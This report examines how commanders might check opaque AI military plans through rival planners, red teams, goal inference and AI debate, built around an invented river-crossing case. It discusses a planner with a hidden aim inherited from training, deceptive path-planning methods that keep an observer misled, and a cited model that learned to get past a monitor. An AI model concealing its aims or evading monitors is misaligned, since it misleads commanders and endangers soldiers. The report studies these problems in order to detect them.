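# Testing opaque AI military plans through debate between rival planners and through red teams

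## AI-made military plans that commanders cannot check

In military planning, a commander's staff turns an aim, such as taking a town or getting a force across a river, into orders that units can follow. The United States began using artificial intelligence to sort drone footage in 2017, and in the last few years its armed forces have tried using it for planning. Here, a "planner" is an AI system that proposes courses of action to a commander, and a "course of action" is one candidate plan for reaching the commander's aim. "Staff officers" are the people who do the same work as a planner.

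A future AI planner may produce an opaque plan, one whose reasons the commander and staff cannot fully follow or check. Such a plan could look strong and do well in every simulation, yet the commander still could not tell why it was designed that way. The most troubling possibility is that the plan has a hidden purpose, meaning an aim that shapes the plan and differs from the one the commander set.

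Two checks might work without a full explanation of the plan. A second, separately built planner could argue against it, or a group of people, perhaps with AI help, could look for flaws in it. No published experiment has tested the whole arrangement on real plans, so the case for it rests on evidence about its parts.

### From an aim to an order

*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains that staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the intelligence, terrain and supply data that bear on a decision. Each staff section handles part of the information and passes its judgments upward. American joint doctrine divides this work into seven steps, which The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)* summarizes: planning initiation, mission analysis, course of action development, analysis and wargaming, comparison, approval, and writing the plan or order.

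Mission analysis comes before anyone proposes a solution, so a mistake in it spreads through everything that follows. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) describes what the staff must produce at this stage. The staff lists the tasks that higher headquarters has ordered and those the orders only imply, the limits on what the force may do, the facts planners can rely on and the assumptions they have to make. It also identifies the risks and what the commander still needs to know before deciding, then restates the mission in one sentence.

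Next the staff drafts several courses of action. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) gives the usual tests. A course of action must be feasible (the force can do it with the time, space and resources it has), suitable (it accomplishes the mission), acceptable (it balances cost and risk with the advantage gained) and distinguishable (it differs significantly from the others, so the commander has a real choice). The staff then plays each one through against the enemy's likely responses, compares the results and recommends one. The commander approves it, changes it or sends the staff back to work.

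Of these tests, acceptability leaves the most room for a hidden purpose. Feasibility is largely a matter of fuel, distance and time, which a staff can check with a map and a calculator. Whether a gain justifies the losses depends on how much weight each gets, and two plans can both look reasonable even if they are based on very different judgments about the value of lives. With a human staff, the commander can at least ask the officer who recommended the plan why it involves one risk and not another, and the officer can explain.

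### What AI does in this work in 2026

The most quoted figures come from the Nellis sprint, an Air Force experiment hosted by the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis in Las Vegas in September 2025. Six companies and one in-house team brought software, and American, Canadian and British operators worked on problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, written by Henley, reports that the best tool produced courses of action in under a minute and that 97 percent of them were viable and tactically valid. The people took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their courses of action met the same standard.

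Richards and Arrington attach two qualifiers to that comparison. The company behind the 97 percent had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents before its software worked on the problem, and the experiment was a two-week sprint rather than a full deployment. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports further qualifiers from Col. John Ohlund, who directs the project. The organizers deliberately put the operators under stress, outside their normal training, and gave them an hour. None of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan. Because the sprint compared a tool working on prepared data with operators working outside their training, it is weak evidence about how the tool compares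 with a practised staff doing its usual job.

*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that in an earlier sprint in the same series, the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. By May 2026 the Air Force had connected several of the tools. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team finished five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier.

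Those experiments concern single strikes and short problems. The Thunderforge prototype is meant to help the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe with the larger tasks of "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment", in the words of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to technology companies (Defense One, 2025). The unit chose Scale AI to lead the project in March 2025. That June, the Indo-Pacific command was preparing to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. An official said it would be the command's first use of such tools in the exercise (Defense One, *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025).

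In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network, software that continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds. It does not select or strike targets on its own, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well it works. The Pentagon had set a July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, including Agent Network. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had not said where the projects stood.

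The most advanced use of AI in real combat has been the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines many streams of intelligence on one map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude, and accounts of its role differ. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as a sophisticated add-on interface that helps to synchronize Maven's other modules and does not itself recommend targets. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets with precise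 locations. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use and has cleared other companies' models for its classified networks.

Maven generates courses of action, as the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), these include the unit best placed to strike, its direction of attack, and the munitions. Each is a plan for hitting one target. The public accounts do not show an AI system deciding how to fight the campaign.

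### How far these systems are from an opaque plan

On the public evidence, each of these systems makes plans that at least some people can follow. At Nellis, people could judge which courses of action were viable, which they probably could not have done without understanding the plans. One operator there called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", a base for staff officers to build on.

The best measurement of the gap is MA-Bench, a test of mission analysis. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave twenty language models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve staff documents, and graded the resulting briefs against 1,257 requirements written by experts. The best model met 62 percent of them. Across the models in the main test, the pass rate was 58 percent where a single document stated the answer and 33 percent where the model had to infer it. Six in ten failures were omissions. Most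 of the team works at Scale AI, which has a stake in the subject because it is building Thunderforge, although these results don't make the product look good. Nobody asked human staffs to write briefs for comparison, so we can't tell from these scores whether the models are better or worse than people. The rubric contains only what the experts thought of, so a planner would get no credit for noticing something they had all missed.

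Still, the typical weakness in 2026 is that models omit things a competent staff would have noticed, which is nearly the opposite of producing a plan too sophisticated for the staff to follow.

AI tools can already produce plans faster than people can check them, even when the plans are not opaque. The Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in the 2025 sprint with the faulty sensors, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. No staff could read that many in that time. On the first day of Epic Fury, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 170 people. American intelligence had failed to record that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Klare reports that officials blamed human error and thought new technology an unlikely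 cause, but Defense One took the strike as a sign that Maven finds targets faster than people can verify them. On either reading, more time and a second look at the imagery could have caught the mistake, whereas more time would not be enough to check a truly opaque plan.

### An invented example: the river crossing

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A division faces an enemy across a river, and the enemy keeps a strong reserve farther back. The commander's stated aim is to cross with the least loss to the division. An AI planner advises waiting nine days, striking the enemy reserve first, and only then forcing the crossing. It bases this advice on a large number of simulated battles, which the staff cannot work through. A staff member recalls that the planner was rewarded in training for enemy losses, and suspects that it is still pursuing them. A rival planner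 says the division can force the crossing now.

Three quite different things could lie behind the nine days.

The plan may be better. Perhaps the reserve would have caught the division halfway across the river, and the planner has calculated, from more detail than any staff could keep in mind, that nine days of strikes will prevent this. If so, the delay saves lives, and a commander who rejects the plan because nobody can explain it will lose those lives.

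The plan may also contain an honest mistake, where the planner is working toward the commander's aim but has a fact wrong. For example, it may assume that the reserve can reach the river in a day even though the only good road is under water. This is the same sort of error as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

Or the plan may have a hidden purpose. In that case, training rewarded destroying enemy units, and the plan includes the nine days because they put the reserve under fire. The division's own losses come second. "Purpose" here means the result the plan is shaped to bring about, which need not involve malice or anything like a human intention.

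All three look the same from outside, with identical dates, targets and briefing slides, and the same sensible explanation that "striking the reserve first protects the crossing". The remedies differ, because a staff that finds an honest mistake can correct the fact and run the planner again. If the planner has a hidden purpose, correcting one fact may only produce another reason to wait, and every other plan from the same planner becomes suspect.

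A plan's score can fail to reflect the commander's aim. Goecks and Waytowich, at the Army Research Laboratory, had a language model plan a river crossing in a modified version of the game StarCraft II. The score added 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit neutralized, and subtracted 10 for each unit that retreated back over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. If ten units cross, none is lost and five enemy units are neutralized, the score is 100 + 50 = 150. If ten cross, five are lost and ten enemy units are neutralized, the score is 100 − 50 + 100, also 150. A commander who had asked for the least loss would prefer the first result.

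In the experiment, the text-only version of the system had a higher average total score than earlier AI methods but lost more of its own units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because their system gave each unit one order at the start, whereas the other methods steered the units throughout. The researchers used the score only to grade the plans, not to train the language model, so the result is no evidence of a hidden purpose. It does show that a plan can score higher than others and still do worse on what the commander cares about. The Army is still developing the system and took it to a large exercise in California in July 2026. Its program manager called communicating intent clearly to machines a major scientific hurdle, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

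### Rival planners, red teams and red cells

A rival planner is a separately built planner that criticizes the first one's plan or offers a competing one. The two can meet in a debate, where two AI systems argue before a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and each gains only if the judge sides with it. The hope is that the rival will find the plan's weak point and show it to the judge, who then has to settle only one narrow question rather than assess the whole plan. At the river, that question might be how soon the enemy reserve could reach the crossing. The rival's advice deserves no special trust, because "cross now" could also be an honest mistake or serve some purpose of the rival's own.

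A red team is a group assigned to challenge its own side's plans and assumptions. It looks for flaws and need not offer a plan of its own. In this report the term has its military sense, whereas AI companies use "red teaming" to mean attempts to make a model misbehave.

A red cell plays the enemy against a plan. Some forces use that name for any red team, but it is useful to distinguish the two jobs. At the river, a red cell would command the enemy reserve and try to wreck the crossing, while a red team would ask why the division is waiting nine days. The difference matters when a plan has a hidden purpose. If the plan was built to destroy as much of the enemy as possible, it might do very well in a wargame against a red cell, but the division might still lose more soldiers than the commander intended.

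## What a plan can reveal about its purpose without the planner's reasons

Every choice in a plan means giving something up. The staff at the river can see that the AI planner has scheduled nine days of strikes before the crossing. Even if they can't follow its reasons, they can estimate what would be lost by waiting and ask what aim would justify that loss. People reason this way all the time about others who can't or won't explain themselves.

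### Arguing from the plan alone

The simplest way to challenge a plan is to show that one of its predictions is false. The river plan depends on several, for example that the enemy reserve can reach the bank within a day. A critic who doubts this can point to the flooded road and ask for a reconnaissance flight, and the commander can check the photograph without understanding the planner's simulations. One false prediction exposes a flaw, but it doesn't show whether the planner had a fact wrong or whether training for enemy losses biased its estimates. Several errors can be better evidence. Honest mistakes should sometimes favor more strikes and sometimes fewer, so if the plan overrates the reserve's speed, strength and readiness, and each error favors more strikes, chance is a poor explanation. But a plan with a hidden purpose may contain no false predictions, because the planner could predict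 everything correctly and still give the division's casualties less weight than the commander does.

In that case a rival plan can help where fact-checking can't. If a rival planner offers a crossing in which the division would lose fewer soldiers, the first plan's extra losses need another explanation, and nobody has to follow the first planner's reasoning to see this. But the commander must be able to tell which plan is better. Weak players in the Deception Chess games face a small-scale version of this problem when they take advice from stronger players who may be lying. The extra losses may also have an innocent explanation, such as an order from higher headquarters that the rival never received.

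A critic can also look for a single aim that would explain all the plan's odd features. Suppose the strikes continue after the reserve has become too weak to interfere, many of them hit units too far back to matter, and the plan makes no provision for crossing early if the reserve withdraws. These choices would be puzzling from a commander who wants the least loss, but all three would be expected from a planner that is still maximizing enemy losses. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) gives language models a similar task, in which they first propose an intention that would account for the behavior and then deduce what follows from it. The critic needs the second stage because an aim invented to fit the oddities will always fit them, so it should also predict something nobody has looked at yet. If the aim is enemy losses, the planner ought to recommend the strikes even when the staff gives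 it the same river with the reserve two weeks' march away.

Some odd features of a plan have no aim behind them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model find its way through small grid mazes. In one version they put a key in the maze but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves went toward it. The model probably had a habit from puzzles in which keys matter, but a critic looking for hidden aims might have concluded that it had collecting keys as a goal. A planner trained on wargames where destroying the reserve usually led to success could have a similar habit.

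### Goal recognition

Computer scientists call the formal version of this reasoning goal recognition, or plan recognition. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) describes it as planning in reverse, in which the observer sees part of a plan and must infer the goal. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method kept a goal only if the observed actions were part of an optimal plan for reaching it, so one wasted step could rule out the true goal. The 2010 method instead gives each goal a probability.

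For each candidate goal G, an ordinary planning program computes two costs. One is the cheapest way of reaching G that includes the observed actions O, and the other is the cheapest way that does not. Call the first minus the second Δ. Then

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β × Δ)

where β is a positive constant for how reliably the agent chooses cheaper plans over dearer ones. If Δ is large, an agent with goal G had little reason to do O. Bayes' rule combines this with the prior, P(G), which is how probable the goal seemed beforehand:

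P(G | O) ∝ P(O | G) × P(G)

In one of the paper's examples, an agent wanders across an 11-by-11 grid toward one of six possible goals, never taking the shortest path to any of them. After six steps, the walk has added about 3.2 units to the journey of an agent bound for goal A, compared with the best alternative, but only about 0.8 for an agent bound for goal C, so C is more probable than A. By the eleventh step, only the true goal, E, remains a serious candidate.

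The method also did well in tests on six kinds of planning problem, although it often left several goals tied when given only a small part of a plan. In one problem, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. An average of six words tied as most likely when a tenth of the actions were visible, compared with 1.13 when all of them were.

The observer's task was much easier in these tests than it would be in a war. Ramírez and Geffner assume that every action has a fixed effect, that agent and observer both know the starting situation completely, and that the observer has a list of possible goals. If a planner's hidden purpose is missing from the critic's list, the formula divides all the probability among the wrong goals.

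### The river crossing in numbers

At the river, the rival planner can supply the costs. Suppose it is right that the nine days save no soldiers, so that under the stated aim they are pure excess, while under the suspected aim of enemy losses they are no excess at all. A simplified version of the formula makes the likelihood of the plan proportional to exp(−0.3 × excess days), with the same constant of proportionality for both aims. The likelihoods are then exp(−2.7), or about 0.067, under the stated aim and 1 under the suspected one. If the staff thought beforehand that there was a 1 percent chance of this hidden purpose, the new figure is

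(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.067) ≈ 0.13

The suspicion has grown thirteenfold, and the odds are still nearly seven to one against it.

The answer depends heavily on the 0.3, which is invented. It means that each wasted day makes a planner with the right aim about a quarter less likely to choose the plan. A constant of 0.1 would give an answer of 2 percent, and a constant of 1 would give 99 percent. To measure the constant for a real planner, someone would need to know how often it wastes time when its aim is right, which is hard to find out when the staff is unsure of its aim.

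The calculation also assumes that the rival has judged the excess correctly. If it has misjudged, and the wait does no harm under the stated aim, a planner with the right aim would be as likely to choose the wait as one with the wrong aim, so the nine days would not be evidence of a wrong aim. The table divides the probability among the three explanations of the nine days, with some chance given to this error.

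| Chance that the rival has misjudged | The wait is sound | Honest mistake | Hidden purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 87% | 13% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| 20% | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 92% | 6% | 2% |

(The last column includes the few cases in which the planner has a hidden purpose and the wait happens to be sound anyway.)

A modest doubt about the rival removes most of the suspicion. At 20 percent, the likeliest explanation by far is that the first planner was right to wait, because the staff began with 99 percent confidence in its aim. A more extravagant plan would barely change this. Had the planner asked for ninety days, the probability of a hidden purpose would still be under 5 percent, since the one-in-five chance that the rival is wrong would remain. What does change it is evidence on the narrow factual claim on which the two planners disagree. (The rival's agreement can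 mislead as well, if both planners share the same misjudgment.)

### Many aims fit the same plan

Goal recognition starts from a list of goals. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer a whole reward function, a rule that scores every outcome, from an agent's behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all reward functions under which a given behavior is optimal. That set always has more than one member, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behavior equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward stays ambiguous even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behavior, so more data of the same kind does not remove the problem.

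The method can still recover useful information in practice. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, applied it to language models trained on human preferences. They collected many answers from each model before and after that training, and taught a second network to pick out the "after" answer from a group. This network's scores correlated at 0.89 or better with the reward used in training. The developer of a military planner might be able to do the same, because it would have the earlier version and could generate thousands of plans, but a staff with one plan for one river could not. Beigi and colleagues also concede that several rewards can produce the same behavior, and aim only to find one that explains the change. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) keeps a probability distribution over the possible rewards instead of choosing one, and uses its spread to measure how ambiguous the evidence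 is. That approach seems better for a critic, who could then give the commander a range of possible aims.

To infer a plan's purpose, a critic also needs an accurate model of the battle. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied observers who are slightly wrong about how an agent's actions change the world, or about how much the agent discounts the future. They proved that, with the standard methods, an arbitrarily small error of either kind can put the inferred reward off by about half the maximum on their scale, which makes it nearly unrelated to the true reward. This is a worst case, and many small errors will do less harm. But at the river, how actions change the world includes how fast the reserve moves, which the two planners dispute, and discounting includes how a soldier saved today compares with one saved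 next week, which the commander may never have specified.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behavior into a reward and a decision procedure, which turns the reward into actions and may do so badly. Any reward is then compatible with any behavior, because some procedure, however odd, leads from one to the other. At the river, a planner would wait nine days if it sought the least loss but overrated the reserve, if it sought enemy losses and calculated perfectly, or if it sought the greatest possible loss to its own division but was very bad at achieving it.

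The last of these sounds absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule it out if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Reversing both the reward and the procedure leaves the behavior the same and hardly lengthens the description, so an agent that competently avoids losses and one that seeks them with perfect incompetence are about equally simple. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as a reward of zero paired with a procedure that produces this exact behavior whatever the reward. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't necessarily help. Their argument was about people, but it doesn't depend on anything specific to them.

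They conclude that an observer must bring in assumptions, which behavior alone can't supply, about what counts as a sensible aim or a competent choice. A staff knows, for example, that nobody built the planner to destroy its own division, and it may know from earlier exercises that the planner is competent at timing a march. It may also know what training rewarded. If the staff member's recollection about enemy losses raises the prior from 1 percent to 10, the same nine days give a posterior of 62 percent rather than 13. The recollection, which doesn't come from the plan, therefore adds a great deal to the case against the planner.

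A clean record would not show that a planner has the intended purpose. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that knows exactly what each treatment does for its usual patients. It then has to treat new patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has done so far but lead to opposite treatments for the new patients. They also consider an AI that has picked up an objective other than the one its observers measure. Unless the observers can assume something about how the two objectives are related, they can infer nothing from its past behavior about what it will choose in a new setting. A planner that saved lives in every exercise could have done so because destroying the enemy was also the way to save lives in those exercises.

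### Plans that look innocent until late

Ambiguity can also be deliberate. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) starts with the example of a convoy taking an important person to one of five places while an assassin's controller watches the route. The convoy tries to keep the controller wrong or undecided for as long as possible. It can show the false, by heading for a place it does not mean to visit, or hide the real, by choosing a route that suits several destinations equally well.

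Their observer uses a simplified form of Ramírez and Geffner's method, in which only the traveler's present position matters. The observer compares the distance left to each goal with the distance to it from the start. The traveler can run the same calculation, and so can work out in advance where the observer will catch on. If the real goal lies a distance a from the start, the decoy lies b from the start, and the two are c apart, the observer can stay fooled until the traveler is

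(c + a − b) / 2

from the real goal. If both goals are 10 kilometers from the start and 6 kilometers apart, that is 3 kilometers. No route can fool this observer any closer in.

Masters and Sardina tried several strategies on 50 route-finding problems from video-game maps. The shortest routes had an average length of 215.9. Routes that went to the decoy first averaged 375.2, or 74 percent longer. Their best method avoided every position at which the real goal would look most likely. It fooled the observer at every check, and its routes averaged 248.7, or 15 percent longer than the shortest. A rival planner that couldn't reliably measure a 15 percent difference would miss a purpose hidden this way.

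The shortest routes also left the goal unclear fairly often, even though they were not meant to deceive. Halfway to the point where concealment becomes impossible, the observer was wrong or undecided about 40 percent of them. This is a problem for a critic who treats ambiguity as suspicious. Masters and Sardina assume a naive observer who does not expect to be deceived. A wary observer would do better against deceivers but would also accuse many honest travelers.

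Later work has made the deceiver more flexible. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, extends the idea from routes to plans in general, the extension most relevant to courses of action. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler, two of whom work at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, use a learning system in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* so that the deceiver no longer needs perfect knowledge of its surroundings. In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), the agent advances about equally toward the true and false goals and turns only near the end. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) adds a second observer, so that one path can inform a friendly observer and mislead a hostile one. Midway through one of its runs with a decoy, the observer was close to 100 percent confident in the wrong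 goal. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), by Cao, Xu and colleagues, addresses the harder case of an observer who can learn from earlier encounters.

In all of this work, the researchers set out to hide the goal. Their results are evidence that concealment takes few resources and is fairly easy to compute, but not that a planner trained for some other job would begin to conceal its aims.

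A plan for the river crossing can leave its purpose unclear even if the planner isn't trying to hide it. Suppose that for the first four days, strikes on the reserve both protect the crossing and add to enemy losses. A planner with either aim would order them. By the fifth day the reserve can no longer interfere, so further strikes would only add to enemy losses. In path-planning, the place where the traveler stops always reveals the real goal, but here the division finishes on the far bank under either aim. A critic would do better to look for the point where the two aims call for different actions and check what the plan does there. The commander could then approve four days of strikes and decide about the rest on the fifth.

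### Rejecting the plan and proving the purpose

Suppose the reconnaissance flight confirms the rival's claim that the road is under water and the reserve cannot reach the river in time. The commander now knows that the nine days are wasted and can reject the plan. On the figures above, the probability that the planner had a hidden purpose is still only 13 percent. The evidence shows that the plan is bad but doesn't settle the planner's purpose, which the commander doesn't need to know to cross the river.

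It is even harder to prove that the planner meant it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish strategic deception, a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to bring something about, from simply being wrong. They discuss a model trained to summarize loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal something, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely that it had just acquired a reflex for harsher wording. The bank would want the summaries thrown out in either case.

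They warn that claims about what a model believes and wants may have no definite answer for current systems. As a partial remedy, they suggest varying what the model has reason to believe across closely related situations and checking whether its behavior changes to match. The staff at the river could tell the planner about the flooded road and see whether it drops the nine days, as it should if they were an honest mistake, or gives another reason for them.

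If each plan counted as independent evidence, a second plan as wasteful as the first would raise the 13 percent to 69, and a third would raise it to 97. But the plans may share a cause. A planner that overrates the speed of enemy reserves will do so at every river, so three identical delays might come from one mistake rather than the suspected purpose. The staff has to choose tests in which the mistake and the suspected purpose would lead to different plans. A division waiting to cross may not have time for these tests, but they can continue after the crossing and would help the staff decide whether to use the planner again.

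Conversely, a planner with the wrong aim can still produce a good plan. If nine days of strikes are the safest way across, a rival will find nothing better and a fact-checker will find nothing false. The commander loses nothing by accepting the plan, but still doesn't know what the planner will recommend when causing more enemy losses would put the division at greater risk.

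## How two AI planners would debate a plan

A rival planner's objection is useful only if the commander can tell whether it is right. If nobody on the staff can follow either planner, the commander has two opaque plans instead of one. Debate is one proposed solution to this problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. Supervising AI on such tasks is now known as scalable oversight. The paper does not discuss war, and some of its assumptions fit war plans poorly.

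### The rules

Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveler should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have picked Bali after Bob's first statement and Alaska after Alice's reply, but now only has to find out how long an expedited passport takes. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, which may be well after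 the judge first feels sure.

Each reply attacks one point, so neither debater lists all the merits of Alaska or Bali. A single false point defeats an argument, however many good points surround it. A debater who changes position also loses. If Alice answered "Bali" with "Hawaii", Bob should win, because she would have given up on Alaska. These rules keep the debate short by having it follow a single branch of the enormous tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can't say which moves were good but can count the score at the end and so learn something about which player is stronger.

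### Why a lie should be hard to defend

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues think this claim should be tested in each setting, but they give a case where it is clear why lying would be harder.

Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below one million, and the judge has no time to count them. Bob asks for her count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and after about 20 steps they are arguing over one number, which the judge checks. A false total has to end in a false statement about a single number, because the counts for each pair of halves must add up to the count Alice already gave. If the total was true, Bob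 loses whichever half he picks.

Ordinary arguments don't divide so neatly, but a liar can face similar trouble. In a game that Irving and colleagues played informally, two players looked at a photograph that the judge couldn't see and argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog. The honest player said that a certain spot was the cat's green eye. The other called it a blade of grass, and then had to explain why there was no green just above or below it. Each lie needed another to support it, and the honest player usually won.

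This advantage disappears if the opponent can't find the false step. The opponent may face an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can efficiently locate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) is among the latest attempts to write rules against such arguments, but it covers only conclusions that small errors don't overturn. The advantage also disappears if the judge doesn't recognize a good refutation, and experiments with human and AI judges have had mixed results.

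### What the theorem proves

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

Without help, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If one AI system supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, as in a sudoku. If an opponent may then object once, the judge can also settle questions of the form "is there a proposal that survives every objection?" Each further round adds another layer of reply and counter-reply. When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer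 can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes within its limits. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem the theorem covers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it tempting to conclude from the theorem that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, but argues that oversight research should focus on learning. This matters for war plans because a commander can benefit only from debating strategies that the planners learn in training.

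Chance makes war plans harder to debate. Debaters can examine a long simulation in the same way as the count of primes. Alice states the situation at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half is false, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. But this works only if each step has one possible result. Otherwise, a dishonest planner can present a simulated battle in which every event is plausible but the whole sequence is nearly impossible. Suppose the division has an even chance of winning each of twenty engagements. Its chance of winning all twenty is about one in a million, but no single win would look suspicious. Fixing the random numbers in advance solves this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, and they leave the problem open.

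A claim about many simulated battles is easier to challenge. If the planner at the river reports that 8,700 of 10,000 simulated crossings succeeded, the rival can dispute the total, then repeatedly halve the set of runs and pick a half whose count it disputes. After at most 14 halvings, the two planners will disagree about a single run, which the staff can replay. The replay would expose a planner that misreported its simulations, but it would not reveal errors in how the simulator models the river.

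### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 could not hold a debate of this kind, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. In the debate, an honest player argued for the true digit and a liar argued for another, and they took turns revealing three real pixels each. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9 percent of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent.

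The comparison isn't exact, because the judge in the debate chose between two digits rather than ten, which made its job easier, although the liar could use whichever of the nine false digits worked best. The liar also had to name a digit at the start. When it could adapt its story during the debate, the honest player's success rate with six pixels fell to 74.4 percent. A staff that ran a debate about a plan would therefore do well to have both planners write down their answers and main reasons first. Beyond that, the experiment provides little evidence about planners, because it involved no language or human judge, and neither player could fake a pixel.

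### The river crossing as a debate

The judge must decide whether the division should wait nine days to cross the river or cross now. The AI planner opens by claiming that waiting raises the chance of a successful crossing. The staff can't check this claim because it summarizes thousands of simulated battles, so the rival planner asks what it is based on.

The planner makes three sub-claims: the enemy reserve can reach the bank 24 hours after the crossing begins, the division needs 36 hours to cross if it starts now, and nine days of strikes will leave the reserve too weak to interfere. The rival has to refute only one. Checking the reserve's speed would require someone to fly over the flooded road, so the rival disputes the 36 hours. It argues that this figure is right for one bridge, but that a bridging column will bring a second tonight, and with two the division can cross in 18 hours.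 The planner replies that the column is three days away.

The two planners now disagree only about when the bridging column will arrive. The column belongs to the division, so a staff officer can radio it to find out. If it arrives tonight, the division will be across the river six hours before the reserve can reach it, so the planner's argument for waiting fails and the rival wins. If it is three days away, crossing now would leave the division split between the two banks when the reserve arrived, so the planner wins.

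But the planner would then have shown only that waiting nine days is better than crossing today. With a second bridge due in three days, the best plan may be to cross then, which neither side proposed. A perfect rival would have opened with that plan and won, but a real one may miss it, so the staff should ask whether the fact that decided the debate suggests a third plan.

### Rival plans, or one plan and a critic

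In that debate, each planner defended its own plan. Alternatively, one planner could propose a plan and a critic could say whether it agrees and why.

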